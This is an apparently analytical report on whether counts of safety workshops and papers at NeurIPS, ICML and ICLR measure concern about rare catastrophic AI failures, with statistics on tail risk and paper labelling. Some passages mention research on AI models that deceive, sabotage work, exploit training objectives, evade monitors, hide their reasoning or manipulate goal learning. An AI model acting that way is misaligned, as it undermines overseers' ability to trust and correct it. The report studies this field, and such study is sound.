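# Safety workshops and papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as a measure of concern about rare catastrophic failures

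## What would it mean for machine learning to pay attention to tail risk?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals. The three largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Since about 2016 all three have hosted workshops on the reliability and safety of AI systems, and the number of accepted papers labeled "AI safety" has grown many times over. People cite these numbers as evidence that mainstream researchers now take rare, catastrophic failures seriously. They may be right, but a paper count is only indirect evidence of what researchers think, and "rare, catastrophic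 failure" covers several quite different worries.

### The three conferences

ICML is the oldest of the three conferences, and 20,456 people attended its 43rd annual meeting in person in Seoul in July (ICML, 2026). NeurIPS dates from 1987 and has the highest attendance. It drew 1,354 people in 2010 and, according to NeurIPS (2025), about 26,400 registrants in 2025. ICLR first met in 2013 and has caught up quickly, accepting 5,357 of 19,525 submissions this year (ICLR, 2026).

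When researchers say that a paper "got into NeurIPS", they normally mean the main track. Authors submit a finished paper, several reviewers score it, and more senior researchers called area chairs weigh the scores. The conference accepts roughly one submission in four and publishes those papers in its proceedings, the permanent record. A main-track paper helps a career in machine learning as much as a good journal article does in other fields.

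A workshop is a smaller, one-day meeting on a single theme, attached to the conference and chosen from competing proposals. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops as an informal venue for work in progress. Many workshops take papers, usually with lighter review, but NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning that they are not published in the proceedings. The same research can therefore appear at a workshop one year and in a main track the next, so adding the two counts together may count it twice. Unlike a paper, a workshop shows that a few organisers (NeurIPS allows at most eight) wanted a meeting on the subject, and that the workshop chairs expected other people to come.

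### Rare inputs, rare losses and events without precedent

Statisticians call the far ends of a probability distribution its tails. Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are very unlikely but very harmful. People who write about machine learning use the phrase loosely for three situations, which differ in what anyone could do to measure them.

Some researchers take tail risk to mean rare inputs on which a model errs. For example, a driving system trained on millions of upright lorries may fail to recognise one lying on its side. Much of the research on robustness (how well a model keeps working when its inputs are altered, noisy or unlike its training data) deals with cases like this. But the harm from an error on a rare input may be trivial. A photo app that mislabels an unusual breed of dog has a problem with rare inputs but poses no meaningful tail risk.

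Another kind of tail risk is a rare error that causes a very large loss, even when the input is ordinary. An AI agent that tidies up files might, once in ten million runs, delete a hospital's patient records. With enough logs, somebody could measure how often this happens and how large the losses are, much as insurers do with fires.

Catastrophic failure means very large or irreversible harm, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI. The people who worry about it mostly have in mind something that has never happened, so its probability cannot be estimated from past frequency. Any estimate has to rely on a model of the steps that would lead to it, on near misses, or on expert judgement. Some of the people who worry most do not think such a failure is especially unlikely. If they are right, "tail" is the wrong word, but the probability is just as hard to estimate.

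Progress on one of these doesn't necessarily carry over to the others. A method that helps a camera see through fog contributes to work on rare inputs, but the claim that it also helps us understand loss of control needs its own argument.

### What a good test score leaves out

The standard machine learning paper reports an average score on a test set. Averages miss tail risk for two reasons. First, rare failures may not appear in the test set. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a test set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of containing it. Second, an average gives every error the same weight, whether it is a misspelt name or a fatal drug dose.

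A perfect test score is less reassuring than it seems because it only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails with probability p on each use, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

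Medical researchers have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper gives the formula for n above 30.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A popular AI product quickly reaches a billion uses, and a 0.03% failure rate would then mean 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure.

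The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also objects that the bound's pessimism compounds when analysts combine probabilities. Adding the upper limits for ten components with no observed failures assumes that all ten have their highest plausible failure rate at once. But the rule can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to ten thousand, and malicious users look for the inputs that the testers missed.

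How much the missing failures matter depends on what they cost. Expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability times its cost. Suppose a hypothetical system is used a billion times. In 1% of uses it makes an ordinary mistake that costs $1, for a total of $10 million. Once in a hundred million uses it fails in a way that costs $10 million, so ten failures cost $100 million and make up over 90% of the expected loss. Halving the rare failures would save $50 million, compared with $5 million for halving the ordinary mistakes. But halving the ordinary mistakes would raise accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, a publishable result, while halving the rare failures would not visibly change it. A test set of 10,000 examples would also be unlikely to reveal the drop in rare failures, since it has only one chance in 10,000 of containing one.

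Neither calculation works for a catastrophe without precedent. The 3/n rule requires repeated trials, but we have only one world to observe. Expected loss requires a probability, and assuming one in a thousand rather than one in a million makes the result a thousand times larger. No test set can be used to tell which assumption is closer.

In a field that judges systems by average scores, paying attention to tail risk would mean working on failures that barely affect those scores. Researchers would search for bad behaviour deliberately (red-teaming) instead of waiting for it to turn up in a random sample. They would work on limiting the damage when a system fails, and they would study how events that have never happened could come about. Some of this work exists and some of it appears at the three conferences, but its extent is hard to judge from a count of papers.

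### From a researcher's concern to a number

An indicator is something countable that stands in for something hard to count, and it is valid to the degree that it measures what people take it to measure. Conference attendance is an imperfect indicator of interest in AI because it can also depend on whether a meeting is held online. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) attributes a spike at ICML in 2021 to the likely effect of holding the meeting online. ICML's own figures show a higher peak in 2020, when 10,806 people attended, compared with 8,863 in 2021. Both meetings were virtual. Attendance fell to 7,103 in 2022, but it would be odd to conclude from this that interest in machine learning was shrinking.

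For safety papers, there are more steps between researchers' concern and the number people quote. A concerned researcher chooses a project, submits a paper and gets it accepted. The paper is then labeled, and the labels are counted.

Concern about rare catastrophic failures may not lead to a safety project. A worried researcher may have no tractable idea, too little computing power or a supervisor with other plans, and then the concern won't show up in the proceedings. Researchers can also take up safety projects without being worried, because a funder pays for the work or because they find the problem interesting.

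Plenty of finished work also never reaches these conferences. AI companies publish safety research in blog posts and in the documents that accompany new models, and academics may post only a preprint or choose a security venue. If they start submitting the same work to NeurIPS, the count will rise without any increase in research.

Acceptance decisions add noise to counts of accepted papers as a measure of concern. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it accepted 5,290. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that this growth makes reviewing noisier, partly because new topics arrive before there are enough experts to review them. At ICLR, authors withdrew 5,042 submissions, about a quarter of the total, before any decision (ICLR, 2026).

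Counting workshops has a different problem, because their chairs deliberately spread the slots across topics. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, recall at least 60 proposals with some variation of "agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) in the title. They accepted a handful, so the accepted list greatly understates interest in agents.

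Whoever does the counting must next label the papers and workshops, because the conferences' own categories offer little help. The 21 subject headings in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) include neither safety nor robustness. ICLR's topic list has one entry for "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", which covers both a paper on biased loan decisions and one on loss of control. A keyword search is quick but crude. Searching the workshop list from NeurIPS (2026) for "safety" finds the Workshop on Child Safety in AI but misses "Who Verifies the Agents? Toward Reliable Agent Development".

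Language models can read whole papers instead, but their average accuracy can hide failures on rare cases. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used one to check 56,800 conference papers for signs of good documentation. They first tested the method on 400 papers that people had labelled by hand. One question was whether a paper stated its research method, which only 5 of the 400 did. The model's answers were 96.7% accurate, but answering "no" every time would have been 98.75% accurate. The model's F1 score, which falls when a method misses the rare cases or raises false alarms, was only 5.7%, and the researchers left that question out of their large-scale analysis. The model did far better on more common features. Safety papers are also a small minority of any proceedings, so a labelling method with high accuracy can still get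 most of them wrong.

### Count, share and motive

After labelling the papers, a researcher can report a count, which is the number of papers on a topic, or a share, which is that number divided by all papers accepted at the same venues that year. The count can rise while the share falls, because the conferences have grown so much. The figures below for 2016 and 2024 come from Coakley and colleagues, and the latest ones come from the conferences.

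| Conference | Main-track papers, 2016 | Main-track papers, 2024 | Latest available |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 569 | 4,035 | 5,290 (2025) |
| ICML | 322 | 2,610 | 6,552 (2026) |
| ICLR | 80 | 2,260 | 5,357 (2026) |

Together the three conferences published 971 main-track papers in 2016 and 8,905 in 2024, about nine times as many. A topic that stayed at 1% of the total would have grown from roughly 10 papers to 89, and a chart of those counts would look like a surge of interest. ICML doubled in one year, from the 3,260 accepted papers listed in Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* to 6,552 in 2026. A topic could have grown from 100 papers to 150 between those two meetings while its share of the programme fell from 3.1% to 2.3%.

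The count of safety papers and the total it is divided by need to cover the same conference tracks. Coakley and colleagues exclude the separate NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. Anyone who counts safety benchmarks from that track but divides by the main-track total will overstate the share of safety papers.

The count of papers is a better measure than the share for judging whether enough people are working on a problem to solve it, because the problem doesn't get harder when other researchers publish more about video generation. A claim that the field's priorities have shifted has to be based on the share.

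Even a perfectly measured share of safety papers would only measure which topics researchers study. Consider a paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. One author might write it out of fear that future systems will fail disastrously under attack, and another because spam filters keep letting spam through. The two papers could be nearly identical, and both would get the same label. Conversely, a researcher who worries deeply about losing control of AI may spend years on the statistics of uncertainty and never use the word "safety" in a title. Learning why people study a topic takes other evidence, such as the harms that authors describe in their papers, their funding sources, and their answers when asked.

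## How has the number of safety workshops changed since 2016, and what limits it?

The number of NeurIPS and ICML workshops with "safety" or a related word such as "reliable" or "trustworthy" in the title rose from 4 in 2016 to 26 in 2026, while the total number of workshops doubled. Catastrophic risk does not appear in any of those titles. But organisers also have to explain publicly why they want a workshop, which gives some evidence of their motives. In 2016, people who worried about catastrophe helped organise one of the four workshops and helped pay for another.

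### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

In June 2016 six researchers ran a one-day workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML in New York. Four worked at Stanford, Oregon State and Cambridge universities, and the other two, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In the call for papers, *CfP*, Stanford organiser Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had performed well would keep doing so when its inputs were new or an adversary had chosen them. The organisers particularly wanted papers on very novel inputs and on situations where failure has serious consequences.

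Steinhardt, Percy Liang and Adrian Weller ran the workshop again that December at NIPS, as NeurIPS was then known, with two new colleagues. In the second call, also titled *CfP* (2016), Steinhardt asked how to deploy autonomous systems safely at a scale where people can no longer monitor them. A new theme, value learning, covered how a system can learn what its users want when their wishes are complicated, and how it should act while it is still unsure. These questions are close to what people now call loss of control. But the call's examples of high-stakes uses were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, whose failures would usually harm a few people at a time. The shorter description on the conference website, NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, does not mention value learning.

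Some of the money came from groups concerned with larger disasters. Steinhardt thanked three sponsors: the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker; the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival. CSER counted 29 papers at the NIPS workshop. It wrote that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. It also said this one had encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on safety. So at least one sponsor valued the workshop as a way to create interest among machine learning researchers, which makes it weaker evidence that the interest already existed, though the 29 papers show that some researchers were interested enough to write about safety.

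Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, looked for work on long-term safety at the same conference. Her *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) described six papers, three of them from the Reliable Machine Learning workshop. One of the three examined an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it, and so may have a reason to manipulate the learning process. Another looked at the drawbacks of rewarding an agent for complying when a person wants to switch it off.

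The third, by Zachary Lipton and colleagues, deals with rare disasters directly. An agent trained by trial and error soon learns to avoid disasters, so they become rare in its recent experience. It then forgets them and eventually repeats the mistake. The proposed remedy, "intrinsic fear", is a separate model that predicts how likely each situation is to lead to a disaster within some number of steps.

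The other half of Krakovna's list consisted of two papers from the main track and one from a workshop on deep reinforcement learning, so a count of safety workshops would have missed all three.

ICML hosted the workshop's third edition in 2017. The description, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, covered robustness, awareness of change and adaptation, but no longer included the question about systems too large for people to monitor. Some of the organisers were probably still interested in control, since ICML (2017) lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli among the four, and they had presented the paper on off switches only eight months earlier. Organisers write these descriptions to attract a broad audience, and may leave out the concern that brought them to the subject.

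Later organisers more readily put "safe" or "safety" in the title, as in Safe Machine Learning at ICLR 2019, Safety and Robustness in Decision-making at NeurIPS 2019, the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022, Next Generation of AI Safety at ICML 2024 and Safe Generative AI at NeurIPS 2024. The word sometimes referred to different problems. For example, the Mexico City programme of NeurIPS 2025 included "Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems", a workshop about robots and self-driving cars that behave unpredictably.

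In 2026 a single workshop series, "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond", reached all three conferences. It met at ICLR in April and at ICML in July, and NeurIPS will host the third edition in Sydney this month. The organisers report in the ICML programme that the first edition received 235 submissions and that they had expected 800 people to attend. In a count of workshops, that edition and the 2016 workshop with 29 papers each count as one.

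### A count of titles in 2016 and 2026

Workshops at NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2026 are counted here by title, using a strict rule and a broad one. The strict count includes only titles containing the word "safety". The broad count also includes titles containing any form of "security", "trust", "reliability", "robustness", "alignment" or "interpretability", such as "secure" or "interpreting". The 2016 titles come from NIPS (2016) and ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), and the 2026 titles come from NeurIPS and ICML. Two NIPS workshops lasted two days, and each counts once.

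| Programme | Workshops | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 50 | 0 | 2 (4.0%) |
| ICML 2016 | 23 | 0 | 2 (8.7%) |
| Both, 2016 | 73 | 0 | 4 (5.5%) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 2 (2.0%) | 18 (17.6%) |
| ICML 2026 | 44 | 2 (4.5%) | 8 (18.2%) |
| Both, 2026 | 146 | 4 (2.7%) | 26 (17.8%) |

The strict rule is nearly useless. It counts no workshops in 2016 because it misses Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, the workshop most obviously about safety. It counts four in 2026. Two are editions of Agents in the Wild, and one is NeurIPS's Workshop on Child Safety in AI. The fourth, ICML's "2nd Workshop on Compositional Learning: Safety, Interpretability, and Agents", is about building complex concepts from reusable parts, and its description doesn't contain the word "safety".

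The numbers are also too small to establish a trend. If each of the 73 workshops in 2016 had the same 2.7% chance of a "safety" title as a workshop in 2026, the chance of finding none would be 0.973^73, or about 14%. The rise from zero to four could therefore have happened without any change in the underlying rate.

Under the broad rule, the number of workshops rose 6.5-fold, but their share rose only a little over threefold because the programmes doubled in size. The 2016 figure also depends on just two groups of organisers. Two of that year's four workshops were the June and December editions of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, and the other two were interpretability workshops that Been Kim helped organise. If the chairs had turned down both groups, the 2016 count would have been zero.

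Some of the rise reflects a change in vocabulary. No workshop title in 2016 contained "trust" or "trustworthy", and ten did in 2026. Six of those ten meet the broad rule only because of that word, and without them the 2026 share falls to 13.7%. Accepting "privacy" and "private" as well also makes the rise look smaller, because there were already two privacy workshops in 2016 and only three more in 2026. Under that rule the share goes from 8.2% to 19.9%, about a 2.4-fold increase. The share rose on every version of the broad rule, by a factor of roughly two and a half to three.

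Many of the hits have little to do with safety in either the narrow or the broad sense. One is an ICML workshop on "Reliable, Controllable and Trustworthy" video generation, where the main problem is that characters change appearance between shots. NeurIPS has one on secure and trustworthy quantum machine learning and another on using interpretability to discover new knowledge inside AI models.

The rule also misses relevant workshops. At ICML it leaves out the Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research, which covers evaluations, safeguards and access controls. It also leaves out "Failure Modes in Agentic AI", whose organisers want researchers to find the smallest reproducible trigger for each failure and then verify a fix.

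ICML has two more workshops outside the rule that deal with measuring rare failures. The organisers of one, on "unknown unknowns", want systems to recognise the limits of their knowledge so that they can abstain, ask or hand over to a person. The other, on statistical frameworks for agents, covers methods that stay valid under continuous monitoring and ways to combine the uncertainty of many components into one bound on the total risk.

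### Where the word "catastrophic" appears

No workshop title or description in ICML's 2026 programme names catastrophic risk, existential risk or loss of control. The word "safety" occurs in 8 of the 44 descriptions, once in the phrase "public safety". The organisers of Agents in the Wild come closest to describing a catastrophe when they warn of "irreversible real-world consequences". They also worry about online communities made up entirely of AI agents, with very little human oversight. A workshop on game theory covers the "systemic risks" of many AI systems reasoning in similar ways.

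None of the 102 NeurIPS titles mentions catastrophic risk either. "Extinction" appears once, in "AI & Science: Evolution or Extinction?", which seems to refer to the future of science.

A search for "catastrophic" would still find many matches, including "catastrophic forgetting", a technical term for a model's loss of old skills when it learns new ones. Catastrophic forgetting was the subject of an invited talk at *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (ICLR 2026), a workshop whose full title includes "safety". The term also appears in a description of a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on agents and databases of linked facts.

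Other safety words have the same problem. At ICLR 2026, the organisers of the Re-Align workshop used "alignment" to mean similarity between the internal representations of brains and of AI models. They counted 688 submissions to ICLR on such topics, up from 443 the year before. The NeurIPS 2025 schedule for San Diego had a workshop on constrained optimisation whose organisers included credit scoring among their "safety-critical domains".

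A workshop can address catastrophe without using the word in its description. The call for the 2016 NIPS workshop also left it out, but an institute for existential risk helped to pay for the event and one of the papers was about agents that repeat catastrophic mistakes. The accepted papers are more informative than the description. The ICLR workshop on trustworthy AI accepted 144 papers, compared with 29 at NIPS in 2016. Judging by their titles, about 14 of the 144 deal with models that deceive people, sabotage work, exploit flaws in their training objective or evade monitoring. One is about whether monitors can detect sabotage, and another is about models that learn to hide their thoughts.

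Two more titles directly concern tail risk. One is "Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities", and the other is about how long a language model can run before it produces something unsafe. Most of the remaining papers fall under the broad definition of safety, with subjects such as watermarks, fairness in intensive care, attacks on image recognition and an interpretable model for traffic forecasts. So roughly a tenth of the papers at a workshop with "safety" in its title are about AI systems that work against the people in charge of them. This estimate is based on the titles at one event, and reading the full papers might well raise or lower it.

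### Rooms, chairs and rejected proposals

A conference can accept more papers by putting up more posters, but every workshop needs a room for a day. ICLR tells applicants that the number of available rooms limits how many workshops it can accept. In 2025 it received only 18% more workshop proposals than in 2024, but accepted twice as many because it added a second day of workshops. A topic that kept the same share of the programme would have had twice as many workshops that year, even if researchers were no more interested in it. The number of NeurIPS workshops rose from 63 in 2025 to 102 in 2026, when the conference expanded from two cities to three.

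The 2026 chairs received many more workshop proposals than they had room for. ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135 valid proposals, or 30%, and its chairs tried to avoid repeating topics, speakers and organisers across workshops. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454, or 22%. At least two reviewers assessed each NeurIPS proposal, but the chairs also wanted a balance among research areas, applications and theory. They acknowledge that some areas were more competitive than others. In their guidance for applicants, Zamzmi and colleagues warned that they might accept only one or two workshops on overlapping topics, even if they received more strong proposals.

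ICML accepted 44 of 247 workshop proposals, or 18%. The two chairs, Neu and Paquette, made the selection without outside reviewers. One of them read each proposal and checked for practical defects such as unconfirmed speakers, which left about 70. They then grouped the remaining proposals by topic, compared those within each group, read them all again and settled the final list over several video calls. They acknowledge that some decisions came down to "our personal taste as scientists". When an established workshop and a new team proposed the same subject, they chose between them case by case.

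Agent workshops at ICML give some idea of how much this kind of selection can hide. At least 60 proposals, or 24% of the total, were on "agentic AI". On a generous reading, 8 of the 44 accepted titles (18%) are about agents. That would make the acceptance rate about 13% for agent proposals and 19% for the rest. Only three of the eight titles contain the word "agentic", and if the chairs' figure of 60 refers to titles like those, the acceptance rate for agents was 5%.

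Safety workshops may face a similar limit, especially now that so many safety proposals are about agents and compete in the most crowded group. If the number of safety proposals to one conference rose from 5 to 50 and the chairs accepted the best two each time, the number of safety workshops on the programme would stay the same.

But the chairs' wish for variety also helps small topics. If they receive only one good proposal on AI governance, they have a reason to accept it. A subject that interests 1% of researchers can then get one of 44 workshops, which is over 2%. This may partly explain why both programmes included reliability in 2016. The selection process therefore probably overstates interest in small topics and understates interest in large ones, so interest in safety could have grown more steeply since 2016 than the rise from 5.5% to 17.8% suggests. Any estimate of the difference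 would be a guess, because nobody has published the number of safety proposals in either year.

We would learn more from the rejected proposals than from the accepted ones. The three conferences turned down 650 valid proposals in 2026 and accepted 186, but they published only the accepted titles. Occasionally there is other evidence of a rejected proposal. The organisers of StRICt (2026), a workshop on "Structuring Reasoning for Interpretability and Control", advertised for reviewers for a NeurIPS meeting in Paris, but its title isn't on the accepted list. The chairs probably rejected it, though the organisers may have withdrawn it or changed its name. It would have counted under the broad rule.

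If the conferences released the titles of all valid workshop proposals, even without the organisers' names, anyone could compare safety's share of proposals with its share of accepted workshops. The number of rooms would not affect safety's share of proposals, but counting proposals would still not be the same as polling researchers, since one team can apply to all three conferences in the same year.

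Paper submissions don't depend on the number of rooms, but calls for papers tend to put safety under a broad heading with fairness and privacy, so a count by heading would mix very different papers. The position paper track is more promising because authors there argue for a view instead of reporting a result, and so have to say what they are worried about, which a workshop title need not do. NeurIPS had such a track in 2025, with two panels in the programme. A reader could gauge whether researchers take catastrophic failure seriously by counting the position papers that argue for or against doing so.

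## How fast has the share of safety papers grown?

Two projects have used language models to count safety papers at the big conferences. Both defined safety narrowly, as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable AI systems. One found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The other found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Measurement error is unlikely to explain an increase of six to eight percentage points. The claim of 25-fold growth is much less reliable, because it depends on nine papers from 2019.

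### From 9 papers to 999

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset from July 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model from DeepSeek used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

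| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The missing NeurIPS papers probably make little difference to the 2026 share, since the three conferences have had similar shares so far. If NeurIPS accepted as many papers as in 2025, and between 6% and 10% of them were about safety, the share for 2026 would be between 7.6% and 8.8%.

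The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, as the total number of accepted papers rose 4.4-fold and safety's share of them rose 25-fold (4.43 × 25.0 ≈ 111). If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, about 40 of the 2026 papers would have been about safety, instead of 999. Almost all of the 999 are therefore due to a change in what the conferences publish rather than to their growth. The 4.4 understates that growth a little, because it compares three conferences in 2019 with two in 2026.

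The share of safety papers hardly changed between 2020 and 2022. It then rose 2.7-fold, from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. Growth has since slowed to 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, or about two percentage points a year.

### Nine papers are a weak base

The Tracker covers every accepted paper, so it has no sampling error in the usual sense, but luck still affects which papers a conference accepts. Suppose researchers had submitted 36 safety papers in 2019 and each had a one-in-four chance of acceptance. On average, 9 would be accepted, but 5 or 13 would not be unusual.

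Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. Under that distribution, the 2019 count of 9 is compatible with an underlying average between about 4.1 and 17.1 (the 95% confidence interval). Replacing the 9 with those two numbers gives a rise in share of between 13-fold and 55-fold. This range allows only for chance in the 2019 count and assumes that the model labelled every paper correctly.

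A later starting point gives a smaller and steadier figure. From 2020, when the Tracker lists 26 safety papers, the share rose about 12-fold, with a range of 8 to 18 to allow for chance variation in that year's count. Pooling 2019 to 2021 as the baseline gives 66 safety papers out of 11,044, or 0.6%, and a 14-fold rise. Either 12 or 14 is a better single estimate than 25.

Labelling errors also distort small shares more than large ones. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect for Pinterest, which uses a language model to help estimate the fraction of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Let θ be the true share, r the fraction of real cases that the model catches, and f the fraction of all other items that it flags by mistake. The measured share is then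 rθ + f(1 − θ). If θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are mistakes.

A 1% false-positive rate, respectable for most classifiers, would have produced 27 false hits among the Tracker's 2,701 papers from 2019. The model found only nine safety papers that year, so its real rate was almost certainly lower. Even if all nine were mistakes, the rate would be only 0.33%. But a rate of 0.2% would make about five of the nine false hits. In 2026, the same rate would produce about 22 false hits in a count of 999, or roughly 2%.

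A constant false-positive rate would make the growth look too small. Subtracting 0.2 percentage points from both shares leaves 0.13% in 2019 and 8.1% in 2026, a 61-fold rise. Missed papers could make the growth look too large, since the model may have missed more of the older papers if they described the same problems in different words. If it caught half of the safety papers in 2019 and nine-tenths in 2026, the true rise would be 14-fold.

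The Tracker's makers publish their prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can dispute a label. But they don't give a rate for either kind of error, without which nobody can correct the figures. Someone could still correct the 2019 base by reading all 2,701 abstracts from that year, which would take about 45 hours at a minute each.

### A second count, in two stages

The other count comes from critics of the field. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people, and they needed a list of safety papers to test this. They chose the narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks should trigger action. Their 69,290 main-track papers date from 2020 to 2025 and come from ten venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on AI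 ethics.

A DeepSeek model first screened every title and abstract, sorting the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was instructed to label unclear papers as safety or ethics, because a later step could remove papers kept by mistake but could not recover those already dropped. The screen kept 3,172 papers as safety papers.

A newer version of the model then reread those papers with a prompt of about 4,100 words that included worked borderline cases. It scored each paper 1 if safety was a side note, 2 if it was a goal as important as any other, and 3 if it was the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that scored 1, which left 2,182 confirmed safety papers, or 69% of those that had passed the screen.

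| Year | Confirmed safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 126 | 16,935 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold while the venues grew 2.9-fold, so the share rose 13-fold. The Tracker's share rose 8.6-fold over the same five years. Chance variation in the 2020 counts of 34 and 26 papers could easily account for the difference. From 2023 onward the two series differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points, and both rose 2.7-fold between 2023 and 2024.

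Silva and Oduro also checked whether their generous screen could have created the trend. In every year, the share of papers they later confirmed was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the screen, and they conclude that the trend is real. This is convincing for the rise in percentage points, which is about six in either series.

The 13-fold figure depends heavily on how strictly the model treated borderline papers in 2020. Adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points to the confirmed shares gives roughly 2% to 2.5% in 2020 and about 8% in 2025, a three- to fourfold rise. The added points make up most of the screened share in 2020 but barely matter in 2025.

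### What kappa measures

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by giving samples of the papers to a model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4, with the same prompts. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of papers that get the same label from both models. This percentage can be high just by chance. If two raters each said "yes" to 90% of papers at random, they would agree 82% of the time.

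Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper should pass the screen, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, but the kappa was only 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). Both models passed most of the papers, so chance alone would produce about 72% agreement, and (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) is about 0.46.

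Silva and Oduro use a traditional scale on which a kappa of 0.46 counts as "moderate". *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a commentary on a medical screening test, describes a stricter scale by McHugh that calls anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "weak". A lenient reading is defensible because kappa falls sharply when one label dominates, even if raters seldom disagree. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.79.

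The share of safety papers rose fourfold in the screened series and 13-fold in the confirmed one, but the models disagreed about which screened papers to confirm. The published figures imply that Gemma passed about 90% of them, compared with 77% for DeepSeek. If Gemma had made the final decision, the confirmed series would probably have been closer to the screened one and shown a smaller rise.

One of the researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed. On centrality, the researcher agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases, which favours the stricter reading. On the screen, the researcher agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, DeepSeek had wrongly kept a paper, such as a study of security in narrow models. The confirmation stage was meant to catch such mistakes.

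This review covered only papers on which the two models disagreed, so it could not detect papers that both had mislabelled. It also provides little evidence about the early years. Apart from papers about race, the sample for the centrality check contained 100 safety papers drawn at random from all six years, and probably only about five of them were from 2020. An estimate of growth depends most on labelling accuracy in the first year, which nobody has measured.

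Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with a list from Roytburg and Miller (2025), *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which studied how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. Roytburg and Miller first searched for papers by keyword. In a test, the safety keywords had a false-positive rate of 41%, so they used another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove the irrelevant papers.

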